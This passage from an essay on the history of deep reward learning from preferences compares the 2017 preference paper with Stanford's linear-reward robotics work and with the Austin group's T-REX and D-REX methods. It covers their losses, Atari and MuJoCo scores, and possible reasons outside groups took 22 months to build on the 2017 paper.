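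The difference is arguably a detail. If Christiano and colleagues had replaced their network with a weighted sum of Sadigh's features, minimising their loss would have given the most probable weights under Sadigh's update, apart from the limit on the weights' length and the allowance for random answers. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, likewise describe the preference paper as extending earlier methods to work with deep reinforcement learning.

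The lack of a deep agent was a small matter, at least for robots. Once Palan and colleagues had a reward, they could train an agent on it with an existing algorithm, and they described that step in only a sentence or two. By then they could rely on OpenAI's published software, so the step was even less of an independent achievement.

The neural reward model is a harder difference to dismiss, because the rest of the robotics method depends on a simpler reward. With a linear reward, the distribution over the weights has a single peak, which makes it practical to sample from the distribution and work out which question would remove the most volume. This is not practical for a network with many thousands of weights, which helps explain why the 2017 team settled for ready-made clips.

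Hand-made features also supply much of the knowledge that a reward model would otherwise have to learn. In Tosser, somebody decided in advance that the features that mattered were the height of the ball, the length of the throw, the number of flips and the distance to a basket. This is feasible for a simulated robot, because the simulator provides every position and speed, but much less feasible for an Atari screen. Even for robots, listing the right features is a good part of writing the reward by hand, which reward learning is supposed to avoid.

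The Stanford group's later work suggests that they took the problem seriously but were not moving toward deep networks. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) describe the same dilemma for methods that learn rewards from demonstrations: some need a rigid structure, such as a linear reward, while less structured ones need a "tremendous amount of data". They instead learned rewards from comparisons using a Gaussian process, which can represent nonlinear relationships between features and reward and still allows the program to choose its questions carefully.

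The group's priority throughout was to ask few questions. In 2020, more than a year after first citing the preference paper, the group was still looking for alternatives that needed fewer answers than the paper's method. It therefore probably would not have built a deep reward model in 2017 or 2018 if OpenAI and DeepMind had not.

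## T-REX: an outside group on both Atari and MuJoCo in 2019

The first outside group to match the preference paper on both Atari and MuJoCo seems to have been at the University of Texas at Austin. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their paper came out in April 2019, 22 months after the preference paper. It was a conference paper, and conferences take submissions months in advance, so the group had probably finished most of the work by the start of that year.

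Rahtz's earlier reproduction aimed to repeat the 2017 method and covered only one Atari game with a score and one behaviour without a score. T-REX was a new method, which the group tested on eight Atari games and three simulated robots.

### Learning from a ranking

T-REX is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The usual methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so an agent trained on it ends up about as good as the demonstrator. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

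Brown and colleagues looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose that, going from the worst demonstration to the best, a robot moves slightly faster each time. A reward for speed explains that order, and an agent trained on it can try to go faster than any of the demonstrations. Ranking one demonstration above another also rules out the all-zero reward, which would score them equally.

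The method begins with a set of demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. A neural network r̂ then learns to predict a reward for each state. If R_i is the sum of r̂ over demonstration i, training minimises

$$L = \sum_{i \prec j} \log\left(1 + e^{R_i - R_j}\right)$$

where i ≺ j means that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i. This is a compact way of writing the preference paper's loss for clear choices, without the ties or the 10% allowance for random answers. Finally, a PPO agent trains on the predicted reward. Nobody answers any questions during that training, and the reward model no longer changes.

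The group used 12 demonstrations for each Atari game, which give only 66 pairs. It therefore cut the demonstrations into pieces of 50 to 100 observations and trained the reward model on 6,000 pairs of pieces, assuming that a piece of a better demonstration is better than a piece of a worse one. That is often false, since a good player has weak moments. To reduce such errors, the group never paired a late piece of a worse game with an earlier piece of a better one. Agents trained this way scored no points in *Enduro*, so for that game the group used whole demonstrations and skipped most of the frames.

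Cutting up the demonstrations adds no human judgement. Twelve items have about 479 million possible orders, so a complete ranking contains at most 29 bits of information. The 2017 Atari agents learned from 5,500 answers, each containing at most one bit. T-REX needed much less human input because the demonstrations already ranged from poor to somewhat better play, whereas the 2017 agents had to discover better play during training.

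### Scores on Atari and MuJoCo

In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from PPO agents at different stages of training on the true reward, and the group ranked them by their true scores rather than by human judgment.

The table compares T-REX with the best demonstration and two imitation methods. Behavioral cloning from observation (BCO) infers which actions the demonstrator took and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The last column repeats the available scores of the 2017 preference agents trained on 5,500 synthetic labels.

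| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Preference agent, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 10,000 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 20 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | – |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | 20 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 13,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
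| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | – |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. It scored higher than the 2017 agents in three of the six games with scores for both and lower in the other three, so by that standard it matches the 2017 result on Atari. However, each T-REX score comes from the best of three training runs. In *Q\*bert*, the agent found a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the reward model predicted the scores of better games poorly, so the high score is weak evidence of the learned reward's quality. In *Pong*, the reward model came to reward long games more than winning.

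*Hero* was also one of the games in which Ibarz and colleagues had seen new agents do badly with a frozen reward model, which T-REX always uses to train its agent. The frozen reward model is still a standard objection to T-REX. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrators of mixed ability, points out that an agent trained on a fixed reward may reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

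On MuJoCo, the group measured how far each robot travelled. The best of nine poor HalfCheetah demonstrations covered 12.5 units, and the T-REX agent covered 46.9. With 24 demonstrations, the best covered 89.9 and T-REX 143.4, compared with 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward. On Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX 15.1, almost as far as the 15.9 covered by an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX did much worse on Ant, where the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6 units and the T-REX agent covered 7.3.

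The MuJoCo agents received the learned reward plus the simulator's own penalty for forceful joint movements, so part of their reward was handwritten. That penalty alone did not get the robots to move forward.

On Atari, the program scaled each predicted reward to between 0 and 1, so an agent could collect more reward just by surviving longer. Christiano and colleagues had hidden the end of each episode to avoid this kind of hint. The T-REX paper describes no such step, though it does describe masking parts of the screen, including the score, the remaining lives and, in *Seaquest*, the oxygen meter.

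### How much people contributed

Two smaller sets of experiments did involve people. In one, online workers watched pairs of the computer-generated Atari demonstrations and chose the better performance. The group collected six answers per pair and used the most common one as the label. These labels were right 59% of the time in *Enduro* and 88% in *Breakout*, the lowest and highest rates. The *Enduro* agent learned nothing, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including *Beam Rider*, where only 63% of the labels were right.

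The other set used recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best player in *Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball* but not in *Ms Pacman* or *Montezuma's Revenge*. No experiment had people supply both the demonstrations and the ranking. The evidence that T-REX can learn from human judgement is therefore no stronger than the evidence that the 2017 method can, and the 2017 method had also taught behaviours that no existing reward described.

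Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with the 2018 combination of demonstrations and preferences. That method had beaten its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using 3,400 labels where T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons. But the difference in results mostly reflects the demonstrators, since a poor player is much easier to beat. In *Seaquest*, the best human game recorded for the 2018 agents scored 101,120, while the best T-REX demonstration scored 600.

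### D-REX: a ranking without a judge

Three of the four T-REX authors soon removed the need to supply a ranking. In July, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX ("Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation"). D-REX first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then runs it with different amounts of noise, taking a random action with probability ε at each step. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

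This works if noise reliably makes behaviour worse. Suppose that the imitating policy picks the best action with probability β, that there are many possible actions, and that one mistake does not lead to others. Over T steps, the expected number of poor actions is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = T\,(1 - \beta(1 - \varepsilon))$$

With 1,000 steps and β at 0.5, the policy takes 500 poor actions without noise, 750 when ε is 0.5 and 1,000 when every action is random. The reward model can then learn that whatever becomes more common with noise is probably bad and that whatever stays equally common does not matter.

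For each Atari game, the group turned ten unranked demonstrations into 100 ranked runs. For each of two MuJoCo robots, they started from a single demonstration. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973 and the *Beam Rider* score from 2,216 to 7,220. The exception was *Pong*, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper. The group also trained agents that received one point for every step they survived. D-REX outperformed them in every game except *Pong*, which suggests that its learned rewards did more than reward survival.

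Brown and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason why few comparisons can go a long way. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a boundary. With randomly chosen boundaries, each one removes about half of the wrong weights that remain, so the number k of comparisons needed to remove x% of them is

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

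Seven comparisons would remove 99%. In practice nobody can draw such boundaries at random, and the pairs in a single ranking provide much of the same information.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wanted to communicate goals that people can judge but cannot write down or demonstrate. The T-REX group had moved far from that aim with D-REX, which uses no human judgement beyond the demonstrations. It keeps only the 2017 method's reward model, its loss and the deep agent that trains on the learned reward.

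### What the group took from the earlier papers

None of the T-REX authors had worked on either preference paper. Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and Scott Niekum were at the University of Texas at Austin, and Prabhat Nagarajan was at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. (Daniel Brown is not the Tom Brown who co-wrote the 2017 paper.) They thank no one from OpenAI or DeepMind in their acknowledgements. They published their own code, and the OpenAI software they report using is general-purpose, consisting of the Baselines version of PPO and a standard collection of test tasks.

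However, Brown and colleagues had read the earlier work. They write that T-REX "builds on the work of Christiano et al.", that both preference papers had shown the loss to be effective for training neural networks, and that their Atari reward network is "similar to the one proposed in" the 2018 paper. T-REX therefore counts as a reimplementation rather than a parallel invention, though it went well beyond the original. It is the best evidence that outsiders could use the central idea for their own purposes.

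The group had its own reasons for wanting a method like this. Brown's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a project to guarantee how well an agent will perform when it learns from demonstrations. Brown's first method needed too much computing for complex tasks, because inverse reinforcement learning often has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for each reward it considers. T-REX was a faster replacement that used rankings to turn reward learning into a classification problem, which needs no agent.

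The formula was also available elsewhere. For the same loss, the D-REX paper cites a 2007 paper on ranking search results and a theory of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A group with Brown's problem could have trained a deep network with a ranking loss without the 2017 paper. But the thesis dates from 2020, and nothing shows that anyone at Austin was trying this before June 2017.

### Looking for an earlier match

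Nine searches, five of the preprint archive arXiv and four of the wider web, found no earlier match from an outside group. They covered preference-based deep reinforcement learning, reproductions of the 2017 paper, theses and workshop papers. They did not include a citation index or a paper-by-paper check of workshop proceedings, so they could easily have missed an obscure workshop paper.

The searches found three near misses. The GitHub profile Raelifin lists Max Harms's Atari version of RL-Teacher, but Harms was not an outsider, and the profile gives no date or results for the code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, 2019), a Delft master's thesis, predates T-REX by about two weeks, but it is about how feedback can guide an agent's exploration. Clarke (2019) does learn rewards from preferences in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, an Oxford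 master's thesis, but it dates from the summer term of 2019, so it is no earlier than T-REX.

The T-REX paper's discussion of related work supports the same conclusion, and its authors had good reason to look for rivals. It cites only the 2017 and 2018 papers for deep reward learning from preferences on Atari. It also cites a 2018 workshop paper in which Aaron Tucker, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell tried to learn Atari rewards from demonstrations alone, but failed even with near-perfect demonstrations and extensive tuning. So at least one outside group was working on deep reward learning for Atari in 2018, but it used demonstrations instead of comparisons, just as Deep TAMER had used ratings.

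A survey from September 2019 gives the same two names. Zhang and colleagues, also at Austin, write that recent work had made preference-based methods "compatible with deep RL", and cite only Christiano's and Ibarz's papers for it. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits T-REX, which came from the same department five months earlier. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly knew of Brown's work, since Peter Stone, a co-author of the survey, sat on Brown's thesis committee, and Brown thanks another co-author, Faraz Torabi, among fellow students in the thesis. They may have finished the text before April or classed T-REX as learning from demonstrations. Either way, the survey left out a matching paper from its own department, so it could have left out others.

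### What a delay of 22 months can mean

Difficulty accounts for some of the delay. Rahtz needed eight months of spare time for a partial reproduction, and the failed attempts to learn Atari rewards from demonstrations suggest that experts found the area hard too. But anyone could have started from OpenAI's free code, and T-REX was simpler than the 2017 method because the reward model and the agent no longer had to learn at the same time. Difficulty might therefore explain a one-year delay better than one of nearly two years.

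A lack of computing power is a poor explanation, because Brown and colleagues ran all their experiments on an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card that a university laboratory could afford. Rahtz had also worked on a private budget.

Lack of interest is more plausible, since few published results seem to have come from OpenAI's code. Researchers who wanted to save human effort, including Brown and colleagues, also objected that the 2017 method needed thousands of labels and "constant human supervision" while the agent learned. The Austin group started using deep reward models once it had a way to avoid these demands.

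The remaining explanation is that nobody had much reason to repeat a published result. Conferences reward new methods, and after June 2017 no one could get credit for inventing this one. A group that was six months from the same result at that point would probably have changed the project until it had something new to report, or dropped it, as Hill and Stein say researchers often do once somebody else has published.

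The 22 months therefore show how long an outside group took to find something worth adding, but not how long another group would have taken to come up with the idea if OpenAI and DeepMind had never published it. That could have taken longer, since T-REX borrowed a loss and a network design that others had already shown to work, or less time, since the first group to succeed would have stood to get all the credit. Anyone who thought of the method in 2018 would have found the preference paper when they looked for related work, and would then have had to write something like the T-REX paper, which adds a new method and cites the old one.
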